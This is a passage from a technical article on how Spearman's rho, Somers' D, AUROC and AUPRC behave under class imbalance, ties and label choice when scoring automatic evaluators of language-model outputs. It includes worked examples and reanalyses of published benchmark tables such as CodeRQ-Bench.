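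The literature on these limits uses more than one version of rho. Standard software computes Pearson's correlation on average ranks, as above. Some statisticians express the ranks as fractions between 0 and 1 and multiply their covariance by 12, which gives the same answer when neither variable has ties. With a yes/no label and untied scores, the maximum is √(3pq) in the first version and 3pq in the second. The second maximum is 0.75 with equal classes and 0.27 at a prevalence of 0.1. *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) derives limits of −0.75 and 0.75 for two yes/no variables in the second version. With Pearson's correlation on ranks, two yes/no variables that always agree have a rho of 1.

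Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, show that rho can be misleading when reported without its attainable range. They study the second version on counts that are mostly zero, which resemble a label with one dominant class. In one of their simulations, the average estimate was 0.35, which seems moderate, but the highest possible value was 0.40. They also analysed 40,284 Spanish insurance customers, of whom 94% had made no motor claim and 91% no homeowner claim. Rho between the two numbers of claims was 0.0031, and the attainable range was −0.016 to 0.17. The association is tiny even relative to that range, so a small rho can still reflect a weak association when the highest possible value is low.

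### The effect of a rare class

Replacing each incorrect output in the example with ten copies leaves AUROC and D unchanged, as the previous section showed. Rho falls from 0.342 to 0.147 if the copies' scores differ very slightly, so that none are tied.

Comparing rho across datasets can rank evaluators in the wrong order. An evaluator with a D of 0.50 on a dataset with 10% correct outputs has a rho of 0.26, while one with a D of 0.35 on a balanced dataset has a rho of 0.30.

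One reason to let a correlation depend on prevalence is that correctness may be a thresholded version of a continuous quality, such as how close a solution comes to working, and one might care about the score's correlation with that quality. Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R²*, estimate this hidden correlation by assuming that the quality and the score follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling. They find that an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a hidden correlation of 0.6 when half the cases are positive and 0.4 when 1% are, so the same AUROC can reflect a weaker underlying relationship when positives are rare. But at an AUROC of 0.8, rho falls much more steeply over the same range, from 0.52 to 0.10, so both AUROC and rho are poor stand-ins for the hidden correlation.

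Dey and Zipunnikov also give a formula that converts rho into AUROC using prevalence. It doesn't apply to the rho that standard software reports, because their definition of rho uses the label's cumulative probabilities without averaging over ties. At a prevalence of one half, their definition gives a useless score a rho of 1.5, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

### Checking the formula on CodeRQ-Bench

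ReCEval is well suited to checking the formula because it averages several continuous quantities and so should rarely give two outputs the same score. The table compares the formula's results with the values that Li and colleagues published.

| Dataset | Correct / all | Somers' D | Rho from the formula | Rho as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoderEval-RE | 70 / 230 | 0.1255 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
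| SWEbench-RE | 21 / 111 | 0.0878 | 0.0596 | 0.0596 |
| ClassEval-RE | 112 / 139 | −0.0218 | −0.0149 | −0.0150 |
| DebugBench-RE | 153 / 252 | −0.0896 | −0.0758 | −0.0758 |

The only difference, in the last digit for ClassEval-RE, is small enough to come from rounding D. For ReCEval, then, rho adds no information beyond D and the class sizes.

The same relationship lets us estimate class balance from published results. When Li and colleagues compared the evaluators with the correctness of the final answers on DebugBench-RE, ReCEval had a D of −0.0843 and a rho of −0.0539. The ratio of rho to D is 0.639, which implies that either 84% or 16% of the final answers were correct. Only 84% is consistent with the AUPRC values in that comparison, which were all above 0.8 even though the evaluators were often close to random.

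VERA is an example of comparing rho across datasets. Dividing each dataset's rho by the highest value possible there with untied scores should roughly recover Somers' D.

| Dataset | VERA's rho | Highest possible rho | Rho as a share of the highest | Somers' D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoderEval-RE | 0.3076 | 0.797 | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| ClassEval-RE | 0.3085 | 0.685 | 0.450 | 0.418 |

VERA has the same rho on both datasets but a somewhat higher D on ClassEval-RE, where the classes are more uneven, which lowers rho. The difference in D is small for datasets of this size and could be due to chance, but the equal rho values are not evidence that VERA performs equally well on both.

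The shares do not match D exactly because VERA's scores contain ties. Its language model gives a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, so many outputs get the same score unless a penalty separates them. Ties reduce the spread of the score ranks, which raises rho relative to D. A reader with only a published table can make a rough correction, which will be less accurate for evaluators that use fewer distinct scores.

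Li and colleagues report a p-value for each rho but none for D or AUROC. The p-values for rho also apply approximately to the other two statistics. A permutation test reshuffles the labels many times and counts how often the resulting value is as extreme as the real one. Reshuffling changes neither the class sizes nor the scores, so rho, D and AUROC rise and fall together and get the same p-value. The published p-values match the usual t-distribution approximation, which should be close to the permutation result. VERA's rho on SWEbench-RE is only 0.195, with a p-value of 0.04, and its D of 0.280 has about the same p-value.

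### Is rho "numerically equivalent to AUROC"?

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, study how researchers test whether a language model's uncertainty predicts its errors. They treat AUROC as one of several rank correlations that could be used for this, and derive how wrong correctness labels distort it. In an appendix, they leave the same derivation for rho to future work, but expect similar results because rho is "numerically equivalent to AUROC" when the labels are discretized.

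Taken literally, this is wrong. Evaluators 1 and 2 have an AUROC of 0.714 and a rho of 0.342, and a useless evaluator has 0.5 on one and 0 on the other. A weaker reading is right. On a single dataset with yes/no labels and untied scores, rho is a straight-line function of AUROC, so both put evaluators in the same order. The function is

rho = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3pq)

with the small-sample factor left out. Its slope depends on prevalence, so the equivalence breaks down between datasets, and ties can break it within one.

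The derivation for rho that Ielanskyi and colleagues postponed would need an extra term for prevalence, unless the classes are balanced and labelling errors are equally common in both. Mislabelling some outputs can change the apparent share of correct ones as well as the measured AUROC, and rho depends on both.

### Removing the dependence on prevalence

Anyone who has the scores and labels can correct rho exactly, even with ties, by dividing the covariance of the ranks by the variance of the label ranks instead of by the product of both standard deviations. Walz and colleagues call the result the asymmetric grade correlation. It is the slope of a regression line that predicts score ranks from label ranks. With a yes/no label, the slope is the difference between the classes' mean score ranks divided by the difference between their label ranks. For Evaluators 1 and 2, that is 2.14/5, or 0.429,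 which equals D.

Edward Cureton introduced the corrected statistic in 1956 as the rank-biserial correlation, which researchers often report as an effect size with the Mann–Whitney test. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) calls the same quantity, 2 × AUROC − 1, the Gini coefficient. The rank-biserial correlation is easy to confuse with the point-biserial correlation, which is Pearson's correlation when one variable is yes/no. The point-biserial correlation computed on ranks is the uncorrected rho.

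### Where rho is useful: graded labels

Rho is more informative when people grade outputs on a scale. Suppose they give four outputs the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an evaluator's scores put them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3 from lowest to highest. If 3 is the pass mark, AUROC is 1 because both passing outputs outscore both failing ones. Rho on the original grades is 0.6 because the evaluator reverses the two failing outputs and the two passing ones. Those errors can't be detected from pass/fail labels.

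Walz and colleagues prove that when every output has a different grade, (rho + 1)/2 is a weighted average of the AUROCs from every possible pass mark, with the most weight on pass marks near the middle. In the example, the three possible pass marks give AUROCs of 2/3, 1 and 2/3, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The weighted average is 0.8, which equals (rho + 1)/2 when rho is 0.6.

This makes rho attractive when the reference is a continuous score, such as the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Turning that score into a yes/no label requires a threshold, and Ielanskyi and colleagues note that such choices strongly affect the labels. Walz and colleagues avoid the threshold in a case study of five uncertainty measures for language models. They compare each measure with four graded correctness scores, for three models and three question-answering datasets, giving 180 combinations.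 They use a rescaled version of their asymmetric correlation, which equals AUROC for yes/no labels and (rho + 1)/2 when neither variable has ties.

The asymmetric grade correlation also depends less than Somers' D on how finely people grade. Suppose an evaluator's score and a hidden quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. If the label records only whether the quality is above the median, D and the asymmetric grade correlation are both 0.56. As the grades become finer, D falls towards 0.41, while the asymmetric correlation rises slightly, towards 0.58. Ordinary rho starts at 0.48, because its maximum is below 1 when the label has only two values, and rises towards the same 0.58.

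Replacing a yes/no label with grades raises the maximum possible rho only if annotators spread their ratings across the grades. For an evaluator with untied scores, the maximum is √(1 − the sum of the cubed shares of each grade). With five equally common grades, it is 0.98. If annotators give 90% of outputs the top grade and divide the rest evenly among the other four, it is 0.52, the same as for a yes/no label with a prevalence of 0.1.

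## Precision, recall and AUPRC

AUPRC can differ between evaluators that have the same Somers' D, AUROC and rho. In the example with ten outputs, Evaluators 1 and 2 tie on all three, but their average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is 0.778 and 0.478 respectively. Evaluator 1 scores higher because it ranks correct outputs in the first two places. However, AUPRC also depends on the share of positives in the data and on which class counts as positive, so the same value can be excellent on one dataset and worse than guessing on another.

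### From the curve to average precision

The precision-recall curve uses the same falling cut-off as the ROC curve. At each cut-off it plots precision, the share of accepted outputs that are positive, against recall, the share of positives that the evaluator accepts. With "correct" as the positive class, the two evaluators give these values:

| Outputs accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
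| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 1, recall | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator 1, precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Evaluator 2, recall | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator 2, precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

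When the cut-off passes a correct output, recall rises by 1/3 and precision rises too, unless it is already 1. When it passes an incorrect output, recall stays the same and precision falls, unless it is already 0. The precision-recall curve therefore zigzags, whereas a ROC curve only moves up or to the right. Both precision-recall curves end at a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3, because precision equals prevalence when the evaluator accepts everything. The curves have no natural starting point, because precision is 0/0 when the evaluator accepts nothing.

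Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the correct outputs:

Evaluator 1: (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/9) / 3 = 0.778

Evaluator 2: (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.478

Each correct output adds 1/3 to recall, so the mean of the three precisions equals the total area of three columns, each 1/3 wide and as tall as the precision at that point. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) defines average precision as the integral of precision over recall. Programs join the points in different ways, so they give somewhat different areas, especially when scores are tied.

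For each correct output, we can take all the outputs that score at least as high, including the output itself, and compute the share that are correct. Average precision is the mean of this share over all correct outputs. AUROC is also a mean over the correct outputs, but it uses the share of all incorrect outputs that score lower than the correct one.

| | Place of correct output | Share of incorrect outputs below it | Precision at its place |
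| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 9 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| | **mean** | **0.714** | **0.778** |
| Evaluator 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| | 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| | 5 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| | **mean** | **0.714** | **0.478** |

There are seven ways to place three correct outputs in a ranking of ten so that 15 of the 21 pairs are concordant. Average precision across these seven rankings runs from 0.478 to 0.778, so the two evaluators have the lowest and highest values.

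The range is wide because average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. Moving a correct output up one place, past an incorrect one, always adds one concordant pair and raises AUROC by 1/21, or 0.048. Average precision rises by 0.167 if the first correct output moves from place 2 to place 1, but by only 0.011 if the third moves from place 10 to place 9. This weighting suits a user who will read only the first few outputs. Evaluator 2 is better for someone who needs to find all three correct outputs, because they can stop after five outputs instead of nine.

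### How prevalence enters

The formula that links precision to prevalence, given in the first section, comes from simple counting. Out of N outputs, the evaluator accepts TPR × pN positives and FPR × qN negatives, and N cancels when one divides the first number by the sum of the two:

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + q · FPR)

The effect of prevalence is easier to see in odds:

accepted positives / accepted negatives = (TPR / FPR) × (p / q)

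An evaluator with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 8, whatever they were to begin with.

| Positives to negatives in the data | Positives to negatives among accepted outputs | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 8 : 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 : 9 | 8 : 9 | 0.47 |
| 1 : 99 | 8 : 99 | 0.07 |

The evaluator would need an FPR of about 0.001 instead of 0.1 to reach a precision of 0.89 in the last row with the same TPR. Precision measured on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a setting where positives are rare, unless it is recalculated with that setting's prevalence.

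The area under the precision-recall curve also changes. If ten copies replace each incorrect output in the example, as in the earlier sections, both evaluators keep their AUROC of 0.714, but Evaluator 1's average precision falls from 0.778 to 0.683 and Evaluator 2's falls from 0.478 to 0.090. Evaluator 1 loses little because it ranks two correct outputs above every incorrect one. Evaluator 2 now ranks twenty incorrect outputs above its first correct one.

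### What a random ranking scores

If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the evaluator accepts the same share of positives and negatives on average. TPR then equals FPR, and the formula gives a precision of p at every cut-off. The curve is a flat line at height p, so the area under it is also p. The chance level for AUPRC is therefore 0.05 on a dataset with 5% positives and 0.95 on one with 95%, whereas the chance level for AUROC is always 0.5.

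On a small dataset, prevalence only approximates the average precision expected from a random ranking. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, gives an example with five documents, two of which are relevant to a search. The relevant documents can occupy ten different pairs of ranks, and the mean average precision over all ten is 0.593, well above the prevalence of 0.40. The mean is higher because average precision averages the precision only at ranks that hold a relevant document, and that document counts towards its own precision. Bestgen found that the gap is large in small collections but below 0.01 from 600 documents upwards, at every prevalence tested.

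Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, derive a formula for the exact value. Suppose m of N outputs are correct and one of them is in place i. It counts itself, and each of the i − 1 places above it holds another correct output with probability (m − 1)/(N − 1). The expected precision at place i is therefore

(1 + (i − 1)(m − 1)/(N − 1)) / i

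A correct output is equally likely to be in any place. Averaging over all N places gives

expected average precision = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m)/(N − 1) × H/N

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. In a large dataset H/N is close to zero and the result is close to prevalence.

For three correct outputs among ten, the formula gives a random order an average precision of 0.450 on average. Evaluator 2's 0.478 is only slightly higher, even though Evaluator 2 ranks 71% of the pairs correctly. With ten copies of each incorrect output, the random average is 0.093 and Evaluator 2 gets 0.090.

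### Why the lowest possible score is above zero

The worst possible evaluator, which ranks every incorrect output above every correct one, has an AUROC of 0 but an AUPRC above 0. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) shows that some combinations of precision and recall are impossible, because the number of false positives cannot exceed the number of negatives in the data.

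In their example, a dataset has 100 positives and 200 negatives. An evaluator with a recall of 0.6 finds 60 of the positives. A precision of 0.2 would require 240 false positives, but there are only 200 negatives. The lowest possible precision at that recall is therefore 60/260, or about 0.23, which occurs when the evaluator accepts every negative.

In general, setting FPR to 1 in the precision formula gives the lowest possible precision at recall r:

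lowest precision = p · r / (p · r + q)

The area under this curve is the lowest possible AUPRC:

lowest AUPRC = 1 + (q/p) · ln(q)

The minimum AUPRC depends only on prevalence. It is 0.005 when 1% of the data is positive, 0.05 at 10% and 0.31 at 50%. Average precision has a slightly different minimum because it sums over individual positives. For the ten outputs, the worst order puts the correct ones in places 8, 9 and 10, which gives (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/3, or 0.216.

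Removing negatives from a dataset therefore raises AUPRC even when the evaluator is no better. Boyd and colleagues note that raising the share of positives from 1% to 50% in this way increases the minimum possible AUPRC by about 0.3.

Averaging over datasets causes a related problem. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts several kinds of fact in a film database. About half of the candidate facts about gender are true, but only about 5% of those about genre are. An AUPRC of 0.4 is therefore worse than guessing for gender and reasonably good for genre, yet a plain average counts the two scores equally. For one published system, the average AUPRC over six kinds of fact fell from 0.733 to 0.680 when Boyd and colleagues rescaled each AUPRC so that the worst possible ranking scores 0.

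### Which class is positive

Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUROC, D and rho unchanged, but it changes AUPRC, which now measures how well the evaluator detects incorrect outputs. With "incorrect" as the positive class, the ranking starts from the lowest score, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are incorrect.

In the example with ten outputs, this reverses the result:

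| Positive class | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.778 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Incorrect, scores reversed | 0.826 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

The five outputs that Evaluator 2 scores lowest, and so flags first, are all incorrect. Evaluator 1 gives its second-lowest score to a correct output, so the second output it flags is a false alarm. Evaluator 1 is therefore better for finding outputs to trust, and Evaluator 2 for finding errors.

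Swapping the classes without reversing the scores is an easy mistake to overlook. Evaluator 1 would then get an AUPRC of 0.609, which looks good on a scale from 0 to 1 but is far below the 0.764 that a random order would get.

Some recent papers report AUPRC twice, once with correct answers as the positive class and once with errors. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports these as AUPR-C and AUPR-E. It tests ways of predicting whether a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. Its own method cuts off the model's reasoning after each step and records the probability the model gives to the answer it eventually chose. The best variant, Con-temp, averages these probabilities with more weight on later steps. A simpler alternative, CoVo-Con, is the share of steps at which the final answer was already the most probable.

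The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the reading-comprehension test Belebele. The model answered about 90% of the 900 questions correctly.

| Method | AUROC | AUPR-C | AUPR-E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance level | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.5539 | 0.9104 | 0.1204 |
| CoVo-Con | 0.7872 | 0.9723 | 0.4976 |
| Con-temp | 0.8416 | 0.9745 | 0.4654 |

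The AUPR-C values look excellent for all three methods because any method better than chance scores between 0.90 and 1. AUPR-E separates the methods much more and ranks CoVo-Con first, whereas Con-temp ranks first on AUROC and AUPR-C. The same reversal occurs with Llama-3-8B, the other model that Yu and colleagues tested on Belebele. A user who wants to catch wrong answers might therefore prefer CoVo-Con despite its lower AUROC, though the margin is small for a test with only about 90 errors.

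The chance level of AUPR-E varies between datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy has a higher AUPR-E on the general-knowledge test MMLU than on Belebele (0.32 against 0.12), but a slightly lower AUROC (0.540 against 0.554). The gap in AUPR-E mostly reflects the model's error rate, which is 29% on MMLU and 10% on Belebele.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses only the error version of AUPRC. It tests how well probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input, detect incorrect tool calls (requests to run outside functions). To compare models with different error rates, it divides each AUPRC by the share of incorrect calls.

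### Reading CodeRQ-Bench's AUPRC

Li and colleagues do not say which class they treat as positive when they calculate AUPRC for CodeRQ-Bench, but it must be "correct", because the weaker evaluators' scores are close to the share of correct reasoning in each dataset. They score around 0.2 on SWEbench-RE, where 19% of the reasoning is correct, and around 0.8 on ClassEval-RE, where 81% is.

The table compares the published values with three reference points: the share of correct reasoning, the expected average precision of a random order without ties, and the lowest possible AUPRC.

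| Dataset | Share correct | Random order | Lowest possible | Six older evaluators | VERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoderEval-RE | 0.304 | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.2963–0.3516 | 0.4615 |
| SWEbench-RE | 0.189 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.1785–0.2165 | 0.3058 |
| ClassEval-RE | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.605 | 0.8044–0.8502 | 0.8869 |
| DebugBench-RE | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.395 | 0.5844–0.7431 | 0.7939 |

VERA's AUPRC is nearly three times as high on ClassEval-RE as on SWEbench-RE, but its lead over the reference point, the share of correct reasoning, is smaller on ClassEval-RE (0.08 against 0.12). Even an evaluator that ranked all 27 incorrect chains on ClassEval-RE above all 112 correct ones would get an AUPRC of about 0.61, twice VERA's score on SWEbench-RE.

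The older evaluators do worse relative to chance on SWEbench-RE than a comparison with the share of correct reasoning suggests. ReCEval's AUPRC of 0.2125 is above that share, 0.189, but if Li and colleagues calculated AUPRC as average precision, a random order of the 111 chains would average 0.221. This chance level applies to ReCEval, which should rarely give tied scores. For evaluators with many ties, the chance level is between 0.189 and 0.221.

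Li and colleagues report that VERA improves AUPRC by up to 0.21. That figure is its lead over ReCEval on DebugBench-RE, where ReCEval ranks the reasoning worse than chance. VERA has the highest AUPRC on every dataset, but its lead over the best older evaluator is smaller, at 0.11 on CoderEval-RE, 0.09 on SWEbench-RE, 0.04 on ClassEval-RE and 0.05 on DebugBench-RE.

Averages over the four datasets also need to be compared with the score from guessing. VERA's mean AUPRC is 0.612 and the best older evaluator's is 0.528. An evaluator that guesses would average about 0.477, the mean share of correct reasoning, which is more than three quarters of VERA's average.

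AUPRC mostly ranks these evaluators in the same order as AUROC, despite its different weighting. Seven evaluators form 21 pairs on each dataset, or 84 across the four datasets, and the two statistics order only five of them differently. Three of those five are on CoderEval-RE, where, for example, SocREval is the best older evaluator by AUROC (0.570 against ReCEval's 0.563) but ReCEval is the best by AUPRC (0.352 against SocREval's 0.341).

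The other two disagreements are on ClassEval-RE and involve ReCEval. ReCEval has an AUROC of 0.489, which is worse than chance, but an AUPRC of 0.824. CaSE has a higher AUROC, 0.520, and a lower AUPRC, 0.812. ReCEval must rank relatively few incorrect chains near the top of its list, but make enough mistakes further down to cancel the benefit in AUROC. There are only 27 incorrect chains and both evaluators are close to chance, so the disagreement may not reflect a real difference between them.

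Li and colleagues describe AUPRC as particularly informative when classes are imbalanced, though other researchers dispute this. The AUPRC they report for ClassEval-RE measures how well VERA finds correct chains, which are the common class. Measuring how well it finds the 27 faulty chains would require computing AUPRC with "incorrect" as the positive class.

### The same scores with a different label

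DebugBench-RE shows how strongly the label affects AUPRC. Li and colleagues compared the evaluators' scores with two labels for the same 252 items: whether the reasoning was sound, and whether the final answer about the bug was correct. They do not give the number of correct final answers, but the previous section's estimate of 84% implies about 211. Comparing VERA's ratios of rho to D under the two labels, which cancels the effect of its tied scores, gives the same number.

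| Label | Share positive | VERA's AUROC | VERA's AUPRC | AUPRC minus share positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound reasoning | 0.607 | 0.7176 | 0.7939 | 0.187 |
| Correct final answer | about 0.837 | 0.6410 | 0.9007 | 0.063 |

VERA predicts correct answers less well than it predicts sound reasoning, as one might expect of an evaluator designed to judge reasoning. About 211 answers are correct but only 153 chains are sound, so at least 58 correct answers rest on faulty reasoning. AUROC is therefore lower for correct answers than for sound reasoning. AUPRC is 0.11 higher because its chance level is 0.23 higher, which more than offsets the weaker ranking.

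When the label changes, AUPRC rises for all seven evaluators, while AUROC falls for six. The exception is ReCEval, which remains below chance on both statistics. Its AUPRC against the final answers is 0.818, almost three times VERA's on SWEbench-RE, but a random order would be expected to score higher.

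## When many outputs get the same score

Automatic evaluators often give many outputs the same score, especially when they answer "pass" or "fail" or rate outputs from 1 to 5. AUROC and Somers' D treat these ties the same way, so either can still be calculated from the other. Spearman's rho gets larger as ties become more common, so it can rank two evaluators in the opposite order to D on the same data. When scores are tied, AUPRC depends on which software computes it.

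### How common ties are

A fine scale does not prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses to 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and tied 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, whereas the reference scores tied only 16%. When GPT-5's scores differed, they agreed with the reference about which response was better 68% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers the agreement to 55%.

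In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from which GPT-4 had already picked a favourite and had 12 models rate each response separately, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 10. Results for two of the models are below. The last column counts each tie as half right.

| Judge | Scale | GPT-4's favourite scored higher | Tied | Agreement with half credit |
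| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 51.2% |

Fewer ties don't necessarily mean a better evaluator. The longer scale removes half of InternLM2.5's ties, but the model's agreement stays close to 50% because it ranks the newly separated pairs wrongly about as often as correctly.

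Other ties are between outputs that the judge can often tell apart when it compares them directly. In a second test, Landesberg showed GPT-5 both responses at once and asked which was better. The test included 3,662 pairs to which GPT-5 had given tied scores when rating each response separately, but which the reference had not tied. GPT-5 chose one response over the other in 98% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

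Girrbach and colleagues get finer scores from a single rating. They average all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of using the number it writes. A model that splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8 then gives a score of 7.5. For most judges, this method matched ordinary 1–10 ratings with ties broken at random, or beat them by up to 5 percentage points. It failed for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, which did not follow the new prompt.

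### Half credit and the tie correction

AUROC gives a tied pair half credit, which is what a coin flip would get on average, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) mentions two rarer conventions, an optimistic one that gives ties full credit and a pessimistic one that gives them none. An evaluator that gives every output the same score would have an AUROC of 1 under the optimistic convention, 0 under the pessimistic one, and 0.5 with half credit, the same as guessing.

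A tied pair counts as 0 in Somers' D, midway between −1 and 1, and as 1/2 in AUROC, midway between 0 and 1, so D = 2 × AUROC − 1 holds with any number of ties.

Two new evaluators of the same ten outputs show how rho differs. Evaluator 3 scores each output either "high" or "low", and it gives "high" to five outputs, including all three correct ones. Evaluator 4 gives every output a different score and ranks the three correct ones second, third and fourth.

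| | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | AUROC | Somers' D | Spearman's rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 3 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.655 |
| Evaluator 4 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.570 |

Evaluator 3's six ties count for three points, which makes up for its having three fewer concordant pairs. Both evaluators also give the correct outputs a mean rank of 8 and the incorrect ones a mean rank of 4.43. But rho divides by the standard deviation of the score ranks, which is 2.87 for Evaluator 4 and 2.5 for Evaluator 3, because Evaluator 3's outputs all have rank 8 or rank 3.

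The size of this effect follows from the spread that each tied group removes. The squared deviations of t consecutive ranks from their mean add up to (t³ − t)/12. Giving all t outputs the average rank removes that amount from a total of (n³ − n)/12. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − T), where

T = Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n)

and the sum runs over all groups of tied scores. Rho is its untied value, from the formula in the section on Spearman's rho, divided by √(1 − T). Evaluator 3 has two groups of five, so T = 240/990 = 0.242, and 0.570/√0.758 = 0.655.

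Standard software makes this correction automatically when it computes Pearson's correlation on average ranks. This is presumably what *Play Favorites* (2025) means by a "tie-corrected" rho in its comparison of language-model ratings with human ones.

The increase in rho from ties depends mostly on the size of the largest group of tied outputs. The table gives this increase for a large sample if D stays the same.

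| How the scores are distributed | Rho compared with its untied value |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equally common scores | × 1.005 |
| Five equally common scores | × 1.02 |
| Two equally common scores | × 1.15 |
| Five scores, one of them given to 80% of outputs | × 1.43 |
| Five scores, one of them given to 90% of outputs | × 1.92 |

A 1–5 scale is therefore harmless if the judge uses all of it. The trouble comes from judges that give nearly everything a 4.

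The correction can rank a flawed evaluator above a perfect one. An evaluator that ranks all three correct outputs above all seven incorrect ones, without ties, has a rho of 0.798. A judge that passes the three correct outputs and one incorrect one has a rho of 0.802. Its D is lower, at 0.857 compared with 1 for the perfect evaluator. Rho compares the ranks with a label that has two values, so it tends to be higher when the scores also have two values.

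### A reversal on ClassEval-RE

Something similar seems to have happened in CodeRQ-Bench. On ClassEval-RE, the code-summarising dataset, the debate-based evaluator MAD\* beats SocREval on three of the four statistics Li and colleagues report and loses on the fourth.

| | Somers' D | AUROC | AUPRC | Spearman's rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAD\* | 0.2209 | 0.6104 | 0.8494 | 0.1588 |
| SocREval | 0.1680 | 0.5840 | 0.8345 | 0.1814 |

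Ties are the likely cause. Without them, the formula would give a rho of 0.151 for MAD\* and 0.115 for SocREval. The published values imply a T of about 0.09 for MAD\* and 0.60 for SocREval. SocREval rates reasoning from 1 to 5, and its T would be 0.60 if about 84% of the 139 chains of reasoning got the same rating. For MAD\*, no single score can cover more than about 45% of the chains. These figures are estimates because Li and colleagues averaged three runs, and an average over runs with different ties need not match any single pattern of ties.

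The evidence is clearer for the plain LLM-as-Judge, which has a D of −0.0089 on the same dataset and a rho nearly five times as large, −0.0418. All four of its published values are exactly what one would get if the judge gave 138 chains the same score and one correct chain a lower score. Its rho therefore depends on a single chain. (The three runs would have had to agree, which is plausible for a judge that almost always gives the same answer.)

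SocREval's higher rho reflects slightly stronger evidence that it does better than guessing, even though MAD\* separates correct from incorrect reasoning better in this sample. In the permutation test described earlier, D varies less around zero when the scores have many ties. Multiplying rho by √(n − 1) gives the number of standard deviations between the observed D and zero, which is 2.13 for SocREval and 1.87 for MAD\*, in line with the published p-values of 0.033 and 0.062. D and AUROC are better measures of how well an evaluator separates the classes.

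### Pass/fail verdicts

When an evaluator only says "pass" or "fail", the statistics reduce to simple functions of the confusion matrix. The ROC curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under the two straight segments is

AUROC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

AUROC here is the average of the evaluator's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, known as balanced accuracy. Somers' D is TPR − FPR, which medical statisticians call Youden's J. Evaluator 3 has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 2/7, so its AUROC is 0.857 and its Somers' D is 0.714, as before.

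Rho becomes the phi coefficient:

phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN))

For Evaluator 3 this is 15/√(3 × 7 × 5 × 5), or 0.655 again.

Rao and Callison-Burch prove that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are equal for yes/no verdicts. Spearman's rho equals Pearson's correlation because ranking a variable with two values only shifts and stretches it. Tau-b equals phi because there are TP × TN concordant pairs and FP × FN discordant ones. Somers' D is not in this group because its denominator doesn't depend on how many outputs the evaluator passes.

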